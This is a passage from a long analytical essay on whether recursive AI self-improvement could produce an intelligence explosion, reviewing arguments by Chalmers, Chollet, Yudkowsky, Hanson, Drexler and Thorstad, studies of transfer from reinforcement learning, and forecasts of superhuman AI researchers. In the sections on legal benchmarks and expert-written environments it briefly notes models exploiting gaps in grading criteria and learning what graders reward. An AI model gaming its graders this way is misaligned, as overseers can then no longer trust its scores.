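For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers gives a second version that does not mention it. It needs two capacities, which he calls *G* and *H*:

- *G* amplifies itself. People can build systems with more of it than they have, and a system with more of it can build systems that have proportionately more still.
- *H* is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. A high enough level of *G* must guarantee any given level of *H*.

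If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, *G* will explode, and so will *H*. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of *G* and some specific reasoning ability as an example of *H*. He adds that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level overall if it could design better systems. Chalmers thus described in 2010 the argument that AI companies now make about systems that program.

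The condition on *H* is the generality that Good included in his definition. It can fail even if the condition on *G* holds. Imagine that a series of systems improves at programming by 10% per generation, starting from a skill of 1. Each system also chooses treatments for a rare disease, on a scale where the best doctors score 100. Better programs get more out of the existing patient records, but the records contain only so much information, so

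treatment skill = 80 × programming skill / (programming skill + 1).

| Generation | Programming skill | Treatment skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 60.7 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 72.6 |
| 49 | 107 | 79.3 |

Programming skill grows explosively while treatment skill never reaches 80, even though the two always rise together. Chalmers calls his condition a correlation between capacities, but his formal definition also requires that *H* have no ceiling below the level that matters.

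Chalmers also argues that a system can get past such ceilings without having *H* itself, if it can create other systems that do. In the example, a superb programmer might build a system that runs clinical trials and collects the missing records. This makes the argument more plausible, but the pace would then depend on how quickly patients recover rather than how quickly programs improve. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations a "substantive open question", but suspects they are strong enough to make any explosion an interesting one.

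### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His central claim was that general intelligence does not exist. He thought intelligence is specialized, as an octopus's is for being an octopus and a person's is for being a person, and that nobody could make either more intelligent just by improving its brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an AI Podcast interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet objects that supporters of the explosion argument never state the definition of intelligence it relies on.

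Chollet supported his claim with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, if every possible sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, then three heads in a row leave two equally likely sequences of four tosses, one ending in heads and the other in tails. No method of predicting the next toss can expect to be right more than half the time, even after a thousand heads.

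Nobody lives in a world where every sequence is equally likely. If a coin has come up heads a thousand times, it is probably biased or has two heads, and a method that learns from the past will do better than guessing. Yudkowsky uses a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of heads next as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads. A program that always predicts 73% will do slightly better on coins with exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule will come close after a couple of hundred tosses and can also learn any other bias. A person is more general still. Someone who sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will soon spot the repeating pattern, while Laplace's rule will only ever give about a one-in-three chance of heads.

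This is a convincing answer to the theorem. Some methods are more general than others in the actual world, and the theorem places no limit at the human level. But the example does not show that all abilities lie on one scale. Laplace's rule can learn everything that the fixed 73% rule gets right, so it is clearly more general. If one system is excellent at algebra and poor at law, and another is the reverse, neither has all the abilities of the other, and ranking them requires deciding how much each subject matters.

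Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He thought that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not similarly surpass human scientific reasoning.

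That comparison needs caution, because a system can't find out whether a medicine works by playing against itself. Since 2017, the most general systems have also come from training on vast amounts of human writing. This fits Chollet's view that much of human intelligence lies in what a civilisation has stored, but it also shows that a machine can absorb a great deal of it in a few months.

Chollet's other evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can. This reply defeats Chollet's inference, but it is not evidence that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

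The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, citing William James Sidis, a child prodigy who had little influence as an adult. But he rejects Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. Quantum physics helped people build better computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. He expects progress to keep accelerating as people use their tools and knowledge to improve both. If he is right, science as a whole can increase its own capacity without any single mind needing to be able to do the same.

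In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet calls self-improvement real but expects that improving one part of a system will make another part the bottleneck.

### Chiang's doubts about self-improving computers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related case in his 2021 essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argues that an intelligence explosion seems less plausible the more closely people examine its assumptions.

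One assumption is that being more intelligent than others includes knowing how to make someone even more intelligent. Chiang asks why a person with an IQ of 300 should be able to raise another such person's IQ to 350. A blogger's reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, suggests that a step from 300 to 301 seems much easier, and that 50 such steps would reach 350. But smaller steps do not reduce the total increase required, so the reply works only if each step remains possible after the one before, which Chiang doubts.

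An economist's version of this doubt, in a comment published by Econlib, is that smarter creatures show no clear tendency to increase their own intelligence. However, no creature has been able to edit its brain or build a larger one, and developers routinely do both with neural networks.

Chiang also discusses compilers, which are programs that translate the code people write into instructions that a computer can run. A compiler can translate its own code, and at first this looks like self-improvement:

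1. Programmers write a new compiler that knows several tricks for making programs run faster. They translate it with an old compiler that lacks those tricks, so the new one runs slowly.
2. They use the new compiler to translate its own code. The result does the same job but runs faster.
3. They use the faster version to translate the code again. It applies the same tricks to the same code, so it produces an exact copy of itself.

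An optimizing compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) explains that the faster compiler will never find an optimization that earlier versions missed. A self-improving AI would have to understand what each part of its design is for and invent new parts.

Today's research agents can do some of this. Weco's AIDE² found improvements that nobody had given it, so the compiler comparison understates what programs can invent. The comparison has held up better on recursion, because in a small test, an improved agent that took over the rewriting ended up doing no better than the engineers' agent.

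*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* also argues that developers can already raise intelligence without understanding it, by using more computing power. Larger training runs have improved language models at a very wide range of work, which is the best evidence that intelligence is something like a single capacity. But those runs also used broad data, so a larger run on programs alone might not improve a model's knowledge of history to the same extent.

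Chiang also thinks that an explosion requires the generality of intelligence to be unlimited. The blogger replies that there may well be a limit, but it could be far above the human level. The blogger is right, and this matters for Good's conclusion because machines could far surpass people and still reach a limit.

### A few insights or a mass of detail?

If a few general insights make a mind intelligent, one system might find them quickly and improve at everything. If intelligence consists mostly of detailed knowledge, progress will probably be slower, and systems will improve in each field separately. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected their posts, along with a later debate in person and a summary by Kaj Sotala. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion.)

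Hanson compared a mind to a city. Someone could design a city with better roads and subways than New York's, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in what has accumulated inside it. Douglas Lenat had similarly concluded from EURISKO that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge by hand.

Yudkowsky thought a mind was like a car, a machine with a definite design that either works or does not. Similarly, he argued, dialing 90% of a phone number correctly does not partly reach the right person. Human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same parts, so he inferred that a few differences in design must matter enormously. He also argued that there could be "master tricks" for acquiring knowledge faster, like the scientific method. Hanson replied that the important difference from chimpanzees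 might be that humans share what they learn, so knowledge outlives the person who found it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as a self-improvement loop. Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had improved only a small part of the work. Word processing, for example, had done little to improve the thinking behind the words. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance and the team makes it 50% better, the team improves by 2.5%. If the tool accounts for half, the team improves by 25%, which gives it a much better chance of finding the next improvement.

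According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky thought that a process capable of improving other processes would either stall or explode when turned on itself. Hanson thought that most innovation came from many small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he supported this with research on innovation and added that no academic field has progress concentrated in a few heavily cited papers. He also said that AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too cautious.

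The history of language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Models needed a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected, and several companies now have systems of broadly similar ability, so no single team has pulled far ahead with a secret design. But hardly anyone entered the content by hand. One fairly simple training method extracted it from text in nearly every field, which looks very much like one of Yudkowsky's master tricks. The method also made the models more general, which weakens the idea that developers must build up each field separately. No one knows whether a machine will find further tricks of that importance. Hanson granted for the sake of argument that 20 deep insights might each double a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by about a million, which he still thought too little for one system to take over the world.

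### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, questioned the assumption, often made by both sides, that a single agent would improve itself. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described AI development as a collection of tasks. One system could propose network designs, another prepare data, a third test the results and a fourth lay out better chips. Together they would improve the whole set of systems, even if none of them rewrote itself or knew much outside its own task.

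On this view, recursive self-improvement does not need a general agent. The collection of services could still become general, because one of its services would be developing new ones. If a hospital needed a system for planning operations, it could order one. This uses Chalmers's way around the ceiling, with the ability to create medical systems replacing medical ability. People would still decide what to order.

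Drexler's picture is useful because it separates the speed of AI research from the generality of any one system. But each new service would still need suitable data and a way to test it. Some work is also hard to divide. For example, deciding what a laboratory should study next may require knowledge of its equipment, its staff and several sciences at once. In practice, developers train one broad model, because it learns useful things from many fields, and then give copies of it narrow jobs.

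### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the proportionality thesis rather than the idea of general intelligence. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that it "rests on undersupported growth assumptions", and that the defences by Chalmers and by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, do not justify them. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, slow steps hold back fast ones, and physics limits how far machines can improve. Thorstad also points to fields in which computing power has grown exponentially while performance has risen only steadily.

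Chalmers offers little evidence that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main example is that Alan Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above the average person's, yet Turing's led to the computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that small differences in ability can have large effects. But Turing did not use his ability to create a more capable designer than himself, so the example is not evidence that such gains compound.

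Steady performance gains are less secure evidence than they look, because whether growth appears steady depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, the rating rises steadily with each doubling, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each time. Someone therefore has to decide which scale corresponds to intelligence before using these results to support either side.

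Chalmers's paper also contains a partial answer. The loop needs only one kind of machine that can improve itself for long enough, such as the 49 generations in the earlier calculation. Thorstad could reply that nobody has shown even this much, and the public evidence on self-improving programs supports him. But an assumption without enough support may still be true, and machines could surpass people at most intellectual work without becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent. Thorstad's argument counts most strongly against confident predictions of a sudden, enormous rise in intelligence. Chalmers concluded only that people should take the possibility very seriously.

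### What test scores can show

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Researchers have since found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests. They summarise it with a statistical method called factor analysis. It can give each person a single number, the general factor or *g*, which partly predicts their score on every test.

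This pattern does not prove that the brain has one general ability, because many separate abilities can produce it, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Imagine 100 unrelated abilities and ten tests, each drawing equally on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A single factor will then account for roughly 64% of the differences in scores, even though nobody has a general ability. Raising the factor would mean improving dozens of abilities one by one.

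Hanson prefers the explanation that many distinct parts of the brain contribute to each task, which would explain why people's scores on different tasks are correlated. This is one of his 15 arguments against a sudden intelligence explosion by a single system, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the comments, Muehlhauser agrees with a reader that Hanson often asserts more than his sources support. Chalmers adds that whatever explains *g* in people, abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

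Language models also show a general factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported that a single dimension of general capability captured much of the variation in leading models' benchmark scores. A second dimension distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models at the time.

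These results make it reasonable to call one model more capable than another overall, but they don't show how close either is to human ability across the full range of tasks. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on programming and 5, 10 and 15 on choosing research questions. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but all three models are bad at choosing questions. Opus 4.8 was similarly uneven. It got near-expert results on TasteVal but had two papers rejected in the shadow evaluations.

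A factor also covers only what the tests cover. Most benchmark tasks have answers that a program can score, so creative goals hardly appear in them. Hundreds of models on a leaderboard may be variants of a few base models, in which case they provide much less independent evidence than hundreds of people would.

Even a strong factor across every kind of work could have more than one cause. Burnham asked whether skills generalise well or whether developers are working on all the benchmarks at once. A company with a large budget can buy more data on programming, law and medicine, and its model will beat a poorer company's model at all three, even if learning to program does nothing for its knowledge of law. In that case, a system that improved only its programming skill would not become more capable in general. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to train a model on one kind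 of work and measure how its performance on the others changes.

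## Would skill at AI research spread to all other intellectual work?

Researchers have begun to run that kind of experiment, and have found that training a model on mathematics makes it much better at programming but does little for its legal reasoning. Skill at AI research would therefore probably not spread to everything else by itself. But automated researchers could train systems for other fields one by one, or discover a way for a single system to learn almost any job quickly. The forecasters who expect AI to surpass people at everything within a few years base their forecasts mostly on these two possibilities.

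### Three routes to other work

- **Direct transfer.** A model gets better at law or medicine because developers trained it on code, mathematics and AI research. The fields must share skills, such as following a long argument without losing track. The model must also already have the relevant knowledge, since fixing bugs teaches it nothing about inheritance law.
- **Field-by-field training.** Automated researchers build practice tasks for law and a way to score the answers, then do the same for medicine, and so on. They need trustworthy feedback in every field, which may have to come from experts, records or new experiments.
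- **A fast learner.** Automated researchers discover a method that lets a system pick up new work from little experience, as a good new employee does. Such a method has to exist, and automated researchers have to be able to recognise it when they find it. The system would still need some experience of each job.

Any of these could satisfy Chalmers's condition that the self-amplifying skill must bring other abilities with it. They depend on different facts, so poor results for direct transfer are weak evidence about whether a fast learner is possible.

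### Does training on mathematics and code help elsewhere?

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 public models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards. Their 16 tests covered mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely. One model trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points there and 1.7 elsewhere. A coding model trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model invents its own problems, gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere.

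Those 18 models differed in many ways besides the subject they were trained on. To isolate the effect of subject, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions that require knowledge of other subjects. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on the less structured subjects did improve performance in mathematics and programming.

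Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Where and What to Reward?*, the best-controlled study so far. They trained every version from the same four-billion-parameter base model, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a verifier that checked the final answer or from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to predict which answers they will like.

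| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two columns give the percentage of problems solved. The last shows how often a judging model preferred the answer to a reference model's, after adjusting for length. Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only to a limited extent. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many problems from many subjects, still won only 30.3% of its comparisons. Training on conversation raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did.

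The judge and the reward model were both language models, so part of the advantage in conversation may come from both rating the same kinds of answers highly. A similar gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting, so those don't explain the advantage. There was little sign of harm. The score on graduate-level science fell from 43.4% to 38.9% after training with a verifier on questions from many subjects, but the drop is only nine questions out of 198 and could be chance.

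The two studies differ on how often training on checkable problems does damage, probably because they started from different models. A base model has had hardly any practice at answering requests, so almost any practice helps. Hu and colleagues used models that already had some practice, and further training on one subject could weaken what they had learned about others.

Neither study tested how well a model gives professional advice. *QUBRIC* (2026) comes closer because it includes a benchmark of Chinese legal reasoning, which the training did not cover. A model trained on mathematics with a verifier did no better on the held-out benchmarks than one that had only imitated worked examples. Rewarding a model for meeting format rules that a program can check hardly helped either. Training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, raised the legal score by 8.85 points. The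 gain was 12.6 points on open-ended writing tasks and 10.7 on giving advice, but only 3.2 on analysing cases that required detailed legal knowledge. The model had apparently learned to argue better without learning much more law. It may also have learned what this kind of grader rewards, because the legal benchmark uses rubrics too.

Direct transfer therefore occurs but is limited, at least in small models. Larger models may find more connections between subjects. AI research involves designing experiments and weighing evidence, so training on it could help with other sciences more than training on competition mathematics does. Nobody has published a controlled test of that. None of these studies tested planning over weeks or months, which many jobs require.

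### Why checkable fields move first

Reinforcement learning uses a huge number of graded attempts. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks and a model tries each one 16 times. If the tasks are to write programs and each program takes a second to test, 100 computers can grade all 160,000 attempts in about 27 minutes. If the tasks are to write legal opinions and a lawyer needs half an hour to grade each one, the grading takes 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

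Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, looked for the effect of this difference across 22 fields. They counted 55 self-improvement loops and sorted the fields by how people check practical work in them:

1. A program runs a test or compares the answer with a known one.
2. A simulation shows what would happen.
3. Someone reproduces a reported result.
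4. Someone carries out a procedure and measures the outcome with an instrument.
5. Experts judge the work against a rubric, with no known right answer.

Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields at the first three levels. The exceptions were one in robotics and a narrow one in law that classified criminal charges. The total had more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new loops was above the second level, and eight fields still had no loops.

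Gaps in the models' knowledge do not fully explain why some fields are neglected. On exam-style questions, models scored between 67.8 and 80.8 in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, all at the fifth level. Robotic manipulation and single-cell genomics each had a loop, although models scored only 12.8 and 52.8 in them. Tan and colleagues found a strong link between easier checking and more loops, even after allowing for exam scores. The link between exam scores and loops was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for ease of checking. Exam scores also overstate the models' practical ability. On six pairs of benchmarks, scores for practical work were 35 to 83 points lower than scores for recalling knowledge, although most of the pairs compared different systems.

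The comparison covers few fields, and computer scientists may build loops for programming partly because they understand it. A field without a self-improvement loop can still make progress. New general models reason better about law, for example, even if no one has built a loop for it. The figures are good evidence of where automated improvement is easy to set up, but weaker evidence of where AI will stop improving.

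Eryk Salvaggio argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that models' progress in coding need not extend to everything else that self-improvement requires, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains them to produce the kind of text that leads to checkable answers. He also compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, since agents that share the same training choose increasingly similar tasks unless something outside the loop adds variety.

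Salvaggio is right that progress at coding does not imply progress at other work, but this doesn't show that AI will fail to improve at other work. The microphone comparison is a better fit for a group of agents that judge one another's ideas than for AI research, where experiments supply outside evidence.

### Who writes the tests for other fields?

The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that already sells AI companies environments for training models field by field. To teach a model to plan the purchase of a foreign company with borrowed money, for example, a supplier hires someone who does this for a living. The expert designs realistic documents and spreadsheets, a task, and criteria for success. AI agents now speed up parts of the process, including interviewing the expert.

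Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, doubts that this can cover most work. A model will learn to exploit any gaps in the criteria, so someone has to specify exactly what counts as success. Few experts can do this well, even among programmers. It can also take a lot of labor. A typical processor project reportedly has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every one who creates it. Specifications often have to change as the work turns up new problems. Kruer calls problems like Navier–Stokes the best case, because mathematicians had spent decades making the question precise.

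Automated researchers would remove this obstacle if they could write good tests themselves. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The staff design evaluations professionally and may have set a high standard. Still, if models can't yet write useful tests for AI research, their strongest field, they are unlikely to write good ones for psychotherapy without help.

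### A growing gap or a delay?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are setting up a research organisation whose work will include regularly repeating open-ended tests with newer models. Its first results come from the shadow evaluations, in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers. In METR's new tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which also suggests a gap.

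These results are evidence that the gap exists. To show that it is growing, researchers would need comparable measurements of both kinds of work at several dates, which the planned tests could provide.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check and are improving at nearly all of it. In his view, tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on the harder ones but take longer. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He expects four more years of current trends to produce superhuman AI at many tasks that are hard to check.

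Both accounts could be correct for a while. Suppose scores on checkable work are 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 98 in six successive years, and scores on open-ended work follow the same path two years later.

| Year | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| 6 | 98 | 80 | 18 |

Someone who measured in years 3 and 4 would see the gap growing, even though open-ended work was about to catch up. The same measurements would also fit a future in which open-ended work stayed at 20. It matters whether scores on open-ended work keep rising, and for how long, rather than how large the gap is at one moment.

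### A strong result in medicine

According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks predictions about AI, Microsoft said in October 2026 that its Diagnostic Orchestrator beat doctors at diagnosing difficult cases. The company describes its aim as "medical superintelligence".

Answers in medicine are usually harder to check than answers in mathematics, so the result counts against the idea that AI can excel only at code and proofs. Diagnosis is also an important part of a doctor's work.

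But to compare the system with doctors, someone had to mark each diagnosis as right or wrong, so the test was much closer to a checkable task than clinical work usually is. A diagnosis score does not measure skill at noticing that a frightened patient is leaving something out, or at helping someone decide whether a painful treatment is worth another six months of life. AI Forecast Ledger links the result to Geoffrey Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. Hospitals still train them, partly because the job includes much more than reading scans.

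The result is also weak evidence for direct transfer, because Microsoft built the system for diagnosis. It is better evidence for training systems field by field where good records exist.

### Could researchers find a fast learner?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current AI is narrow. He says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as his video editor. Still, he says, it is better at basically everything than GPT-3, from 2020. He expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models, after which he expects systems that can learn as generally as people do.

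Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that a system can raise a score only after someone has defined it, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague ideas into scores that a model can't cheat. He answers that researchers already have good measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. A better way of learning would improve results on many of these measures at once. He also points out that the transformer proved useful far beyond translation, and that reasoning models proved useful beyond the school mathematics and simple programs on which researchers developed them.

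These examples are good evidence that researchers can discover general methods by working on narrow tests, but they don't show that the next method will remove every remaining weakness. By Patel's own account, AI is still narrow after the whole advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6, so it might still be narrow after another advance of the same size. A player of an unfamiliar video game also learns when a move has failed, usually within seconds. A system could become very good at learning games and still struggle to learn diplomacy, where nobody may know for years whether an agreement was wise.

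Patel also argues that automated researchers won't need experts in each field. He paid for a study that compared training data and network designs released between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because AI researchers filtered text better and generated more synthetic text. But the study covered only pre-training, and companies still pay experts to build environments for post-training.

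### The forecasts compared

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, separates skill at AI research from skill at other work. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), exists roughly when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

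All the forecasters in the group expect SAR to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their biggest reason is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of their methods extend trends in AI research, such as improvements in research taste or the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. These methods give dates for SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they don't directly forecast AI's abilities in history or medicine.

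The forecast for TED-AI therefore depends heavily on its arriving soon after SAR. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If TED-AI can't come before SAR, these forecasts imply that, if SAR arrives in 2027, there is about a 71% chance that TED-AI will also arrive by the end of the year. That would leave only months to overcome any shortage of data or feedback in other fields.

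Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes the same step explicitly in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), saying that people could use an SAR to build better AI and quickly reach TED-AI. But he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives around 20%. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated, so he is predicting that this research will find a system that learns fast. Erdil doubts that better software alone, with a fixed supply of computing power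 and real-world data, can sustain many rounds of self-improvement. He gave that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date | Main assumption about other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | None needed |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Automated research quickly leads to wider skill |
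| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None needed |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 | General learning methods, found through checkable measures |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | A system that learns quickly from all kinds of experience |
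| Erdil | The same event | Around 20% before 2029 | Computing power and real-world data remain limits |

These forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo helped write the AI Futures Project's update, and Patel and the project both cite METR's findings about Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Erdil also both think the risk is high enough to plan for, so the difference between 20% and over 50% matters less than it may seem.

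The novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam disputes an earlier step, the claim that AI self-improvement would sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He still expects very fast progress. If he is right, AI could spread to every field without an explosion, as people and AI systems work together on one field after another.

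Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete in tests with the length it can complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR and the companies measure different tasks in different ways, which may explain part of the gap. Still, skills that work well on tidy benchmarks seem to lose much of their value in ordinary work at these companies, before anyone tries to apply them to another profession.

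### What would count as surpassing people?

Some decisions take so long to show results that even a fast learner would get few lessons from them. Examples include how to teach children to read, which trees to plant in a warming climate and how to reform a pension system. An AI system could learn from old records, but these rarely show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. To show that AI was better, researchers could randomly assign 200 schools to follow either its reading programme or one designed by leading experts, but they would have to wait ten years to compare the pupils, even if AI research were automated.

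Other work depends on knowledge that experts can't put into words. A therapist may sense when to stay silent, and the head of a laboratory may know which of two quarrelling colleagues to trust with a delicate experiment. Transcripts leave out much of this knowledge, and a rubric would too. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. Marking separate tasks would miss that work, so a fair test would give AI the whole job and compare what happens to the patients or the laboratory over several years.

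In philosophy, history and constitutional law, experts also disagree about what makes work good. Two historians can accept every fact about the outbreak of the First World War and still disagree about its causes. A test that rewards agreement with experts can show at most that a machine has matched them. A better test would ask historians from rival schools to read essays without knowing who wrote them. If both sides regularly learned more from the machine's essays than from those of the best historians, and changed their own arguments as a result, there would be good reason to think it had surpassed people. If only one side did, the machine might be a better historian or merely a more persuasive member of that school. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people in these subjects too, so people could agree on everything a machine had done and still disagree about whether it was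 ultraintelligent.

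## Could AI progress run away even if people still choose the goals?

An AI system can speed up AI research without outdoing historians or choosing its own projects. Progress could run away even if people keep choosing the goals and leave the rest of the work to AI, provided that choosing goals takes up a shrinking share of the work as AI improves. Rough public estimates suggest that the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

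### The work that people keep

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that only people can do 10 days of it, such as deciding what to study and judging whether the results matter. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster than before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the total speed-up can never exceed 10 times. In general, if people do a share *h* of the work at the old speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster,

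total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

The ceiling is 1/*h*, where *h* is the human share, so cutting *h* from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset the drag from tasks that only people can do. If *h* halved every year, for example, the ceiling would double every year.

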